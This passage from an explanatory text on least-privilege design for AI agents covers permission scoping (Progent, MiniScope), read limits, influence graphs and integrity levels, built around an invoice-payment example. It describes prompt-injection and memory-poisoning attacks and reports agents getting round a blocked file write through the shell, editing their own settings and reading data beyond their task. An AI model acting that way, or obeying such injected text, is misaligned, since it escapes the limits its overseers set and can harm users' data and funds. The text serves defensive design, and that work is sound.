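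In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent emails over Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes allowing three more tools, which is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name, which is a narrowing. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model may follow it and propose adding the tool that sends email, but the solver will mark the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

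Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another set called ASB. The agents completed about as many of their real tasks as before. These runs approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so they do not measure how much refusing expansions would help. Most of the benefit came from the first rules, which the model based on the original request. On AgentDojo, those rules alone brought the rate down to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

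*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver detects any loosening, but that helps only if the approver refuses it. Progent also guarantees only that the scope can't grow without approval, so if the first rules are too broad, they stay that way until the model proposes narrower ones.

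### MiniScope

MiniScope limits the model's role in setting permissions to listing the calls it plans to make. A fixed algorithm then works out which permissions those calls require, and the user approves any new ones.

The permissions are the ones that services such as Gmail already define for outside programs. Each permission covers a group of methods (the operations the service offers), and one method often falls under several permissions, as 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar do. Picking the narrowest permission for each call separately can therefore give the agent permissions it doesn't need. Suppose one call needs either permission X, which covers three methods, or Y, which covers five, and a second call needs Y. Picking separately gives the agent both X and Y, although Y alone would be enough.

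MiniScope instead considers all the calls together. Let x(p) be 1 if the agent receives permission p and 0 if not, and let cost(p) be the number of methods that p covers. The algorithm chooses the values of x that

minimise Σ cost(p) · x(p),

subject to the condition that at least one chosen permission covers each planned call. In the example, Y alone costs five, while X and Y together cost eight.

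Zhu and colleagues compared this with asking a language model for the least permissions. On synthetic requests for ten real services, three leading commercial models matched the algorithm's answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20–34% of the time. The algorithm and its checks added only 1–6% to the running time. They also examined the permissions requested by the ChatGPT and Claude connectors, which link those assistants to outside services, and found six cases of excessive permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only but requested permissions covering 50 methods, including ones that change and delete mail, when 32 would have been enough.

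MiniScope doesn't check arguments, so an agent with permission to send Slack messages can send them to anyone in the workspace, whereas a Progent rule can restrict who receives them. MiniScope's advantage is that it doesn't rely on a model to determine how much authority a plan requires, although hostile text can still change the plan.

Either method is safer with a fixed limit that the model can't change. Progent supports this with permanent rules that take priority over the model's. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* similarly combines a classifier's output for the task with a limit for each role and a list of forbidden combinations.

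### Tasks with no single smallest scope

A task may not have a single least set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that authorise each operation. Xu calls a sufficient set of permissions minimal for a task if no other sufficient set authorises only part of what that set authorises. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, 29.8–33.3% of tasks had two or more minimal sets, each authorising something the others did not. The rate was 3.2% for Google, whose permissions are finer-grained. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so a real agent might meet such cases more or less often.

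For example, either of two permissions is enough to read project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The first, `bigquery`, covers 286 methods, of which 144 change something. The second, `cloud-platform.read-only`, covers 565 methods, of which only 61 change something. A rule that picks the permission covering the fewest methods, as MiniScope's does, would choose the first, but a company worried about damage to its data might prefer the second.

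Vendors' risk ratings often don't help either. Microsoft gives the same rating to two permissions that are each minimal for the same task, although one allows 355 operations and the other allows 11.

Xu offered six models a mix of minimal and larger permission sets, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was less risky than the chosen set on at least one of Xu's four measures and no riskier on the others. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

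A kernel can often avoid the choice by holding one of the broad permissions itself and forwarding only the call the task needs. The component then gets a narrower right than any the vendor offers, and the extra authority matters only if somebody breaks into the kernel.

### The confused deputy

A component with exactly the permissions it needs can still misuse them on someone else's behalf. This is the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988.

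Suppose the company replaces Reader's PDF converter with a shared service that any component can call. The caller supplies a PDF and a filename for the resulting text. The service can also write to the accounts folder, because it records its own running costs there. Reader has no access to the accounts, but it can give the service the name of the accounts file as the output filename. The service then overwrites the accounts with the converted text, because it has permission to write there.

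Every check succeeds because the service has the right to write to the file, and Reader supplies only the filename as text. Capabilities solve this by combining the name and the right in one token, which Reader would have to pass to the service to choose the output file. Reader has no such token for the accounts, so it can't make the request. The service uses its own token only for its own records. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) applies the same analysis to agent frameworks.

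Capabilities don't stop a component from choosing the wrong object among those it may use. Suppose Payer holds payment tokens for two suppliers, Hartley and a printing firm, and a forged note causes it to send the £1,200 meant for Hartley to the printer. The kernel accepts Payer's token for the printer because it is genuine. Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't prevent attacks that pass bad arguments to an authorised tool. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that use only the minimum privileges a task needs, such as tricking an agent into favouring one product over another.

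The kernel can reduce the risk by leaving Payer less to choose. If it issues a token that permits only a £1,200 payment to Hartley for invoice 118, Payer can't redirect the money. But the kernel takes those details from the invoice record, so anyone who can corrupt the record can still choose the payee. Checking the record against the list of suppliers' bank details, which only staff can edit, blocks payments to accounts that aren't on the list, but it doesn't stop a payment to the wrong supplier on the list.

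### Refusals, interruptions and habitual approval

Narrow scopes also block legitimate work. If Hartley adds a £15 delivery charge after Planner has issued its order, Payer's token will be £15 short. A refusal can lead an agent to do something worse, as when Gemini CLI turned to the shell after its file tool blocked a write. The kernel's reply should therefore state what was wrong with the request and where to send it for review.

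Sending every such case to a person can mean frequent interruptions. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of one person's requests to a Gmail agent and found that between 18% and 60% of requests required a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Asking about each method separately gave one simulated user four times as many prompts to answer.

People who see many prompts may stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues' paper on elastic privilege cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how many of the approved actions were harmful, and perhaps nearly all were fine. But a person who almost always approves is a weak check on the rare bad request.

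A builder should therefore save prompts for decisions where a person has information the kernel lacks. Staff can usefully confirm that a supplier has changed banks, ideally by phoning a number they already have. They add little by approving each payment that matches an invoice, because the kernel can check the match more reliably. Counting refusals of legitimate requests is also useful. If one rule causes most of them, changing that rule is better than training staff to click past it.

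### Fixed or elastic scopes

A fixed scope has to cover everything a component might need, and a general assistant might need a great deal. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant with a common type of GitHub access token. To summarise the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools, but the token gives it about 40, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer but would not let the assistant fix code in its next task.

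They propose an elastic scope. The agent starts with a small baseline of rights and can borrow more for a limited time, up to an outer boundary that its owner sets. Each loan draws on a budget that refills gradually, and more powerful rights use more of it. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent can see these weights when it plans, so it can choose a route that uses less of the budget or return a right early.

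Some combinations of rights are forbidden whatever their price. For example, a session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to act on the outside world. After a session has had one of the three, further rights cost 1.5 times the normal price. After it has had two, they cost three times the normal price, and the system refuses the third. Returning a right doesn't reset this, because what the agent has read remains in its context. Sub-agents also inherit the session's history.

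The separate program that issues credentials enforces the budget and the forbidden combinations, so these limits hold even if the agent ignores the prices. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether agents would plan around the prices. The results on privilege labels suggest that some would, but many would still switch to a stronger tool after a few failures. Elastic scopes also add code and settings to the trusted computing base, and an attacker may be able to do harm with a right that lasts only a minute.

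For the invoice system, fixed scopes with a token for each payment are the better choice, because new suppliers are rare enough for staff to add by hand. The case for elasticity is stronger for a general assistant, but its builder should still fix the outer boundary and the forbidden combinations before the assistant reads anything from outside.

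## Limiting what a component may read

A component's reads need limits, as its payments do, even though reading a file doesn't change it. The main reason is that a component can learn more from several records together than any one of them contains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats every read, even a low-risk one, as an action that needs authorisation.

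### How harmless records add up

Suppose the company lets Memory keeper read the staff calendar and the taxi receipts, hoping for more helpful notes. The calendar shows that an employee, Dana, is out every second Thursday morning. The receipts show taxis on those mornings to a street with a hospital. Together they suggest that Dana is having regular treatment. Neither source states this, and Dana may not have told anyone at work.

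Among n sources there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so five sources give 10 pairs and ten give 45. With larger combinations included, the totals are 26 for five sources and 1,013 for ten. Most combinations reveal nothing, but whoever approves the tenth source also approves nine new pairs and probably won't think about each of them.

A clerk with the same access could work out the same thing about Dana, but would hardly have time to do it for everyone. A language model can easily compare records for the whole staff. It could start building profiles without any bad motive, just because it was instructed to note anything useful about the people in the records.

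Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents. A kernel can enforce a crude version of these limits by refusing to let one component read both sources in a listed pair, such as the calendar and the taxi receipts. This doesn't cover pairs that nobody thought to list.

Revoking a component's access does not erase what it has already read. Li and colleagues tested coding agents and found that fetched content was still in the session transcript after the task in all 15 runs. Deleting an agent's memory file also left the file's text in the transcript. If Memory keeper has written a note about Dana's Thursdays, Planner can still read that note after staff remove the calendar from Memory keeper's scope.

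### When a permitted read is still wrong

A scope determines what a component may read, but people can still object to a read that the scope allows. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) can explain why, because it defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information for a given context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which applies the theory to document retrieval, lists five parameters of a flow: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information is shared. A flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of the context.

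Say a physiotherapy clinic invoices the company for treating Dana. Planner and Memory keeper may both read invoices, so the access matrix permits both of these flows:

| | Checking the bill | Writing supplier notes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Dana | Dana |
| Sender | The clinic, through Reader | The clinic, through Reader |
| Recipient | Planner | Memory keeper |
| Information | Treatment dates and price | Treatment dates and price |
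| Terms | Only to check and pay the bill | Kept for any later use |

The second flow is wrong because the clinic supplied the dates so the company could check the bill, and Dana would not expect them in a file about suppliers.

The norms have to come from outside the theory. According to *Privacy Conductor*, an early computer implementation took them from legislation, and later researchers surveyed people about what they considered appropriate. The company and Dana might still disagree about a norm. Once somebody has settled on one, the kernel can enforce the parts it can check, such as the recipient, the fields and the time limit, but it can't check what Planner computes while reading the dates.

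### An experiment on unnecessary reading

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents read more than a task requires. They prepared 1,182 tasks with synthetic records, in 16 fields such as healthcare and finance. Before testing any model, they set a minimum scope for each task, which included an item only if the agent needed it to complete the task correctly. The tests involved no attacker, and the agent could complete each task without reading beyond the minimum scope.

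In one task, the agent needed two blood-sugar results for a patient. It could ask for those two fields by name, or use an asterisk to ask for every field. The full record also contained the patient's national identity number and home address.

All ten agents read data outside the minimum scope. The rate ranged from 7% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, which completed the fewest tasks, to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4, which completed the most. Agents that completed more tasks generally read out-of-scope data more often, but GPT-5.1 did so in only 21% of cases while completing 86% of tasks, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.

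Zhang and colleagues then gave five of the models a prompt about avoiding such reads. The rates fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, but every model kept more than half of its original rate. Confidentiality warnings inside the data didn't reliably help either. Under follow-up questioning, five agents disclosed noticeably more in cases with a warning than in the other cases, and three disclosed noticeably less. (These were different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning.)

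These rates don't estimate how often agents read too much in everyday work, because the researchers built each task around one kind of temptation. They also counted a field as unnecessary if the agent read it only to double-check an answer, which is a strict definition. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Still, the agents often didn't make a narrow request, even though one was available and sufficient in every case involving fields. A kernel that refuses requests for all fields (`*`) doesn't rely on the agent to choose the narrower request.

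Training can also improve a model's judgement about what to disclose. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training models to reason about contextual integrity, using only about 700 synthetic examples, substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure. This affects what a model passes on, but anything it read and did not disclose is still in its context, where a later attack might extract it.

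### Recall and agents that read across applications

Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows is designed to read broadly. It takes a snapshot of the screen every five seconds, according to SecurityWeek, and stores the snapshots on the computer so the user can search past activity. Microsoft planned to release it in June 2024 but delayed it several times over security concerns.

Microsoft then redesigned Recall, and Thurrott's *Microsoft Details How it Made Windows 11's Recall Feature More Secure* lists the changes. Recall is now off unless the user turns it on, and turning it on requires an identity check. Windows encrypts the snapshots and keeps them in an isolated area of the machine, and a filter looks for sensitive information.

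Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher who had broken the first version of Windows Recall, later released a tool that extracts data from the redesigned version. According to Maruccia's *Open-source tool decrypts all private data collected by Windows Recall*, the tool needs no administrator rights and doesn't break the encryption. It waits for the user to log in to Recall and then gets the data through the program that displays it. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes a reply from Microsoft's David Weston, who says that this does not bypass a security boundary and that each login expires after a time. Hagenah says his tool can get around the time limit.

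Even if Weston is right about the boundary, it doesn't limit how much Recall collects. Encryption protects the snapshots from a thief or another user of the same computer, but a malicious program that gets in while the store is open can still take a searchable history of nearly everything the user has done, which Hagenah calls a behavioural profile. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported that Microsoft was testing a much narrower alternative called Context Vault. This separate app takes no automatic snapshots, so it contains only what the user adds by hand.

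Some of the strongest criticism of such features has come from the messaging service Signal. Its end-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices decrypt a message, but an agent that can read the screen sees the message after decryption. In *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025), Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said that an agent handling complex tasks would need access to a user's Signal contacts and messages, and that attackers could exploit that access.

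In their conference talk *AI Agent, AI Spy*, Whittaker and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari compare the separation between an application and the operating system to the blood-brain barrier, and argue that built-in agents break it. They want developers to be able to mark an application as sensitive, which would keep agents out by default, and users to control access for each application. They also want vendors to disclose what their agents read, and protection for researchers who look for flaws. Schneier on Security's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025) notes that Signal had no official way to keep Recall out, so it repurposed a copyright-protection tool to block it.

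Meta, which is adding AI to its messaging apps, says its assistant can't read messages unless a user sends them to it. If so, its read scope is close to what Signal is asking for. Whittaker's warnings were mostly about what could happen. The OECD's *Signal President Warns of Agentic AI Privacy Risks* (2025) classified press coverage of an earlier warning as describing a hazard rather than an incident, because nobody had yet reported any harm.

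### Using a secret without seeing it

Passwords and access keys are short, but reading one can give a component all the rights that go with it. Li and colleagues found that one process could read another's environment variables. They also asked a real model to read a secret stored there, using the same model under three agents and running each agent five times. Codex CLI printed the secret in all five runs and Claude Code in four, while Gemini CLI masked it every time before printing. Nothing in the agents' code required this masking, so another prompt might get a different result. Because the researchers asked for the secret, the runs show that agents could reach it, but not that they would look for it unasked.

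Even when each component has its own user account, it is safer if the component's process never holds the secret. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends injecting secrets from outside. In the invoice system, Payer would hold only a handle, a name such as `company-bank` that is useless by itself. A payment would then go as follows.

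1. Payer sends the kernel a payment request that includes the handle.
2. The kernel checks that Payer may use this handle, and that the payment is within its scope and budget.
3. The kernel adds the real password and sends the request to the bank.
4. It removes any copy of the password from the bank's reply and passes the rest to Payer.

Li and colleagues used a similar arrangement in their own experiments, with a relay outside each container that held the key to the model.

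The kernel must tie each handle to a fixed destination. If Payer could choose the address, hostile text might lead it to have the kernel send the password to an attacker's server. The fourth step is needed because some services repeat part of a request in their error messages. A handle doesn't stop Payer from misusing the account, so the checks on suppliers and amounts are still necessary.

### Smaller reads in the invoice system

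The matrix gives Reader access to the whole mailbox, which is more than it needs. The kernel could instead fetch each new message sent to the company's invoices address and pass Reader only that message. Staff would have to forward any invoice that a supplier sends to somebody's personal address, but that is a small inconvenience compared with the benefit of keeping Reader out of everyone's correspondence.

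Planner usually needs only four fields from each invoice: the number, the supplier, the amount and the due date. The clinic's treatment dates would then stay in the record unless the bill looked wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person responsible for the work, rather than the agent, set such limits together with a privacy reviewer or similar expert.

Planner can sometimes work with a yes-or-no answer instead of the data itself. To find out whether the company can afford invoice 118, for example, it could query the kernel, which would check the bank balance and return yes or no. The kernel should take the amount from the invoice record, not from Planner. If Planner could test whether the balance is at least £X for any X, it could halve the range each time and find any whole-pound balance below £1,048,576 (2²⁰) in 20 queries. Planner could still narrow down the balance by querying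 many invoices, so a cap on queries is also useful.

Data that a component has fetched should also expire. Li and colleagues propose that it should have an owner, a size limit and an expiry date, and that deleting a note should delete the copies derived from it. The kernel can approximate this by starting a new Reader process for each invoice and deleting its scratch folder and transcript afterwards, so that one supplier's details can't carry over into the next supplier's invoice. The kernel can't delete copies outside its control, such as text already sent to an outside company that runs the language model. Expiry also doesn't suit Memory keeper, which has to retain data, so restricting the fields it receives is more important.

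### Sites an agent may read and sites it may act on

An agent that browses the web needs a different approach because nobody can list the useful sites in advance. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's design for its browser, which builds two lists for each task. The agent may read from "read-only" origins and may both read and act on "read-writable" ones. (An origin is roughly a website.)

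For example, a user might ask the agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The agent could only read the recipe site, but could both read and write to the supermarket site. It could not read the user's webmail, and Chrome would hide any advert on the recipe page that came from an unrelated origin. If the recipe page contained hostile instructions, the agent might put the wrong things in the basket, but it could not type the user's address into a form on the recipe site. Since a web address can carry private data, Chrome allows the model to write only known, public addresses.

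When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a separate gating function decides whether it is relevant to the task. This function doesn't see web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. But it relies on a language model to judge page visits, so those decisions may be wrong. Google's first version tracked only the read-writable list, so it did not yet have the design's separate rules for sites that the agent should only read.

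In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how well seven browsers with agents keep sites apart, reporting the results in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). They used hostile text on one site to steal content from another through ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet also met the preconditions for this attack, so their protection depended on the agent not following the hostile text.

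### When a component needs to read widely

Limiting what a component may read makes some work harder. When a user asks an assistant what the company agreed with Hartley last spring, the assistant can't identify beforehand which email contains the answer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge that the browsers that show their agents the least are also much less useful. The results from Zhang and colleagues don't show how much broader access helps, because they designed every task so that it could be done with narrow access.

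Safety monitors have a similar problem. A fraud monitor should detect when two supposedly unrelated suppliers share a bank account, which requires joining their records. Some monitors can work with less data. In Chrome, a second model reviews the agent's proposed actions but receives only metadata about each one, which keeps hostile text on web pages away from it. With only metadata, though, it probably can't tell whether a page has misled the agent about a price.

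The kernel can give a component wide access only while the component needs it. The assistant could first search a list of subjects and dates, then request the two or three emails that look relevant. For one hour each night, the fraud monitor could read supplier names, account numbers and payment dates from the last 90 days, and it could write only alerts to staff. The kernel would close the access afterwards and record what each component had read, though a detailed record is also a new store of private data.

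NVIDIA advises asking the user to approve every exception to an agent's limits, and not letting one approval cover later requests. That makes sense for unusual requests, but a fixed rule is better for a job that runs every night, because people readily approve frequent prompts. In either case, a time limit on access reduces how much a component can read, but doesn't restrict what it learns before that access expires.

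### Inference from permitted data

The kernel also can't limit what a component infers from data it properly receives. If Planner sees three invoices from a law firm that specialises in insolvency while several other bills go overdue, it might conclude that the company is in financial trouble. The kernel can't withhold the supplier and the due date, because Planner needs them to do its job. The model's knowledge of what the law firm does comes from its training, which no read rule covers.

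Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of inference with cases such as deducing a pregnancy from a list of purchases. When questioned after the task, agents disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 53% of these cases on average, the highest rate among the seven kinds of reading studied. The lowest was 9%. The agents did not need the evidence for their tasks, so a narrower scope could have withheld it. When a task does require the evidence, the inference happens inside the model, without a request that the kernel could refuse. The kernel can then only restrict where the conclusion goes, by limiting what Planner may write and labelling the data it has read.

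## Limiting what a component may write

Payer pays whatever orders are in its queue. A component that can write to the queue can therefore move money without any right to use the bank. So can a component that writes data read by another component that adds orders to the queue. Either one would be a shadow controller, which need not be malicious and can work through any data that others act on, including notes, settings, schedules and messages.

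### The influence graph

A builder can find possible shadow controllers by working out which components can affect which others. Let W(A) be the set of things component A may write, and R(B) the set that component B may read. A directly influences B if the two sets overlap:

W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅.

The builder draws an arrow from A to B for each such pair to make an influence graph. Influence also passes along chains, so the builder then adds an arrow from A to C wherever a path of arrows leads from A to C. The result is the graph's transitive closure.

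The access matrix for the invoice system gives six direct arrows, and the closure adds five more.

| Component | Influences directly | Influences through others |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Memory keeper and Planner, by adding invoices | Ledger writer, Payer |
| Memory keeper | Planner, by writing notes | Ledger writer, Payer |
| Planner | Ledger writer and Payer, by adding payment orders | – |
| Ledger writer | Planner, by adding to the accounts | Payer |
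| Payer | – | – |

Reader has no right to the payment orders or the bank, but it can influence every other component. Suppose each invoice record includes a free-text note. A forged email bills the company £1,900 for paper that normally costs £1,200, and claims that Dana agreed the new price by phone, so nobody needs to check it. Reader copies this into the note. Planner would normally query the price, but it accepts the explanation and issues an order. Payer pays it, and no component has made a request outside its scope.

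Ledger writer's influence on Payer is easier to miss. If Ledger writer fails to record a payment, Planner may order the same payment again, and only the kernel's rule against paying an invoice twice would prevent the second payment.

The method is old. Under the "post" rule in Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, if z can write to something that x can read, the analyst adds an arrow as though x could read z directly. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) applies a similar analysis to companies with many agents. It counts a message channel between two agents as influence in both directions, because the reply to a request can carry instructions back. Staff must explicitly allow every arrow in the graph.

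Parisel leaves out arrows whose "influence potential" is below a chosen threshold. This potential measures how far apart the two agents' resources are in the organisation, with extra weight for sensitive ones, but not how much damage an action could do. Planner and Payer both work in finance, so a high threshold could remove the arrow between them. A small system should set the threshold to zero and keep every arrow. This takes little compute, because for n agents with up to m actions each, the calculation compares at most n(n−1)m² pairs of actions, or 2,000 for five components with ten actions each.

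The closure shows only what could happen. Parisel treats it as a conservative screen and doesn't claim that one agent commands every agent it can reach.

### Replacing free text with typed fields

Suppose the company removes the free-text note from invoice records. The kernel now accepts only a supplier from a list of 50, an invoice number of up to six digits, an amount of up to £5,000 and a due date within 90 days.

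Recomputing the closure gives the same 11 arrows, because Reader still writes something that Planner reads. But much less information can pass along them. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ possible records, so each one can carry about 51 bits, or roughly six or seven characters of text, which is too little for a story about a phone call.

Reader still reports the amount and the payee. If it wrongly records £1,900 for Hartley, every field is valid, so the kernel needs information that Reader can't write to catch the error. For example, staff could enter a purchase order with a maximum price whenever they buy something, and the kernel could send staff any invoice without a matching order. Reader could then affect when the company pays for an agreed purchase, but not raise the price above the agreed maximum. Staff would have more work with bills that have no purchase order, such as electricity.

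Staff can remove some arrows. If Planner uses Memory keeper's notes only to look up payment terms, staff can put those terms in the supplier list and stop Planner from reading the notes. Memory keeper then influences no other component, and the closure shrinks from 11 arrows to 8.

### Notes that steer later work

Notes need particular care because they can affect a component long after the task that produced them. Li and colleagues had three coding agents write text to their memory files, and in the next session all three loaded it into the model's input as instructions. Notes in the user-level memory file were loaded in every project, so hostile text from one project could reach all the others. The runs were scripted, so they don't show how often a model would obey such text.

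*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an attack that used such a route. A web agent read a manipulated product page and saved the instructions on it to memory. It later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks.

Outdated notes can do similar damage without an attacker. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng et al., 2026) tested a coding agent on 150 cases with corrupted memory, and the agent acted correctly in 38.7% of them. In one example, the agent's memory wrongly recorded that a branch of a code repository was unprotected, so the agent tried to overwrite the branch. When another program checked and repaired the records before the agent acted, the agent acted correctly in 93.3% of cases and took no unsafe actions. That program also checked the agent's revised plan, so repairing the records may not account for the whole improvement.

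Peng and colleagues also examined 100 real coding sessions. They found 40 candidate cases in which an agent kept relying on old information despite evidence that it no longer applied, leading to failed tasks, corrections by the user or unsafe changes. A language model first selected the cases, and the researchers then checked the cited passages and their order and kept the cases that these supported.

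An agent can mislead itself in this way too. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent building block towers had noted in its memory that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. Erasing this false belief made its towers significantly taller. But a bad note doesn't always cause harm. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) inserted misleading memories while agents worked on websites, and found that these memories caused harm when an agent adopted the advice and then failed to recover.

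### Settings and schedules

A component that can write its own settings may be able to widen its own scope. All three coding agents could edit their settings in bypass mode, and Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI also edited its settings in the stricter "edits" mode in all five runs. It is unknown whether the agents adopt such changes, but settings files can list allowed commands, so a builder shouldn't assume the changes will be ignored.

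NVIDIA recommends blocking an agent from making any changes to its configuration and instruction files, even those in its working folder. Under this recommendation, users can edit the files by hand but can't approve an exception for the agent. One reason is that these files can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically on certain events, often outside the sandbox. A malicious hook in a shared repository could affect everyone who copies the repository.

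In the invoice system, the protected files would include the access matrix, the supplier list, the components' prompts and the schedule of runs. A component that needs one of these changed can ask staff to do it. The kernel should also supply the current time, because a false clock could make Planner pay bills months early. Li and colleagues found that agents ignored a forged date in a note in all 30 runs, because they checked the clock, but accepted a forged time from a tool in all 15 runs.

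### Integrity levels

The riskiest paths in the influence graph lead from untrustworthy data to important actions. Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model ranks programs and data by trustworthiness to block such paths. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) states the model's two rules: a program that reads data below its own level must drop to that level, and a program may not write data above its own level.

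Suppose incoming mail is at level 1 and payment orders are at level 2. Reader reads the mail, so Reader and its invoice records are at level 1. Planner starts at level 2 but drops to level 1 as soon as it reads an invoice record. It can then no longer write payment orders, so the system pays no invoices, whether forged or real.

Biba proposed several versions of the model, and lecture slides from Purdue University compare how much trust in programs each one requires. The strict version forbids programs from reading lower-level data. The low-water-mark version, used in the example, allows it but lowers the reader's level. The ring version lets any program read anything and keep its level, on the assumption that it will process bad input correctly. That assumption may suit a short program that checks whether a date is valid, but not a language model that might follow instructions in its input.

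A useful system therefore needs a trusted step that can raise data to a higher level. The kernel could check Reader's record against the supplier list and the purchase order, then copy the four fields into a level-2 record. Planner would read only the copy. This still requires trusting a short piece of code and the staff who entered the purchase order.

Designs for agent memory differ on who can make a piece of information more trusted. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a note derived from several sources gets the lowest authority among those sources, and only the owner can raise it. *PerMIT* (2026) allows an untrusted value to reach a sensitive action once the user confirms that exact value. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires support from at least two independent parties. In the invoice system, Reader and Memory keeper shouldn't count as independent, because both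 may be repeating the same email.

These rules work only if the level stays attached when a model rewrites the data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests of 49 pairings of a memory system with a model. In 48 of them, merging memories preserved a claim but dropped the limits on how an agent could use it. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. A level can also end up too low, because a summary that takes the lowest level of its sources becomes untrusted if it includes a single outside email. Summarising trusted and untrusted material separately avoids this.

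### Whether rights can spread

The closure describes a fixed matrix. If components can pass rights to each other, a builder also needs to know which rights each could eventually obtain.

The take-grant model represents a system as a graph of programs and objects, with labelled arrows for rights. Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* sets out its four rules. A program with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds. With a "grant" right, it can give the other any right of its own. Any program can also create new programs or objects, with any rights over them, and remove its own rights.

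Under these rules, Planner can pass a right to its helper even if it can only take rights from the helper, not grant them. The helper creates an empty object and keeps take and grant rights over it. Planner takes the grant right over this object from the helper and uses it to give the object Planner's right to issue payment orders. The helper then takes that right from the object and can issue payment orders too.

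This requires both programs to cooperate. Bishop distinguishes such sharing from theft, in which no holder of the right gives it away. Builders of AI systems should use the test for sharing, because hostile text could cause a component to give a right away. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if programs can create unlimited new objects.

More flexible rules can make the question impossible to answer in general. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied access matrices that programs change through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks for certain rights, then adds or deletes rights, rows or columns. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that didn't already contain it. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a given right can ever leak.

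The proof builds a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, out of access rights. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a program in the matrix, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the program holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. The commands reproduce the machine's steps, creating a new program whenever the machine needs more tape, and they grant a certain right only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can determine for every access system whether a right can leak.

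Restrictions on the commands can make the problem solvable:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm always tell whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands never delete anything | No, even if each checks at most two rights |
| Commands never delete anything, and each checks at most one right | Yes |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but the general problem is NP-complete |
| Commands never create anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
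| New programs get no more rights than their creator, and different types can't create each other in a loop | Yes |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, in linear time |

(NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems probably take exponential time in the worst case.)

The original proof of the result for commands that make one change wrongly ignored deletions. Tripunitara and Li (2006) found this error and supplied a correct proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. They also questioned the definition of a leak, which counts a command that merely restores a right deleted a moment earlier. The general problem is still undecidable under a more intuitive definition, in which the right must appear somewhere it was absent at the start.

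Harrison and colleagues stress that a builder may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. But flexible rules for changing rights may leave the builder with no practical way to check where those rights could go, which is a reason to avoid them. This check is easy in the invoice system because only Planner's right to read can spread, and its helpers can't pass it on. But this holds only while the file that contains the matrix is protected from the components.

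### Proposals and separate approval

When a component needs to suggest an important change, it can write a proposal for another party to commit. For example, if an email says that Hartley has changed banks, Reader can propose the new account number, but only staff can put it in the supplier list.

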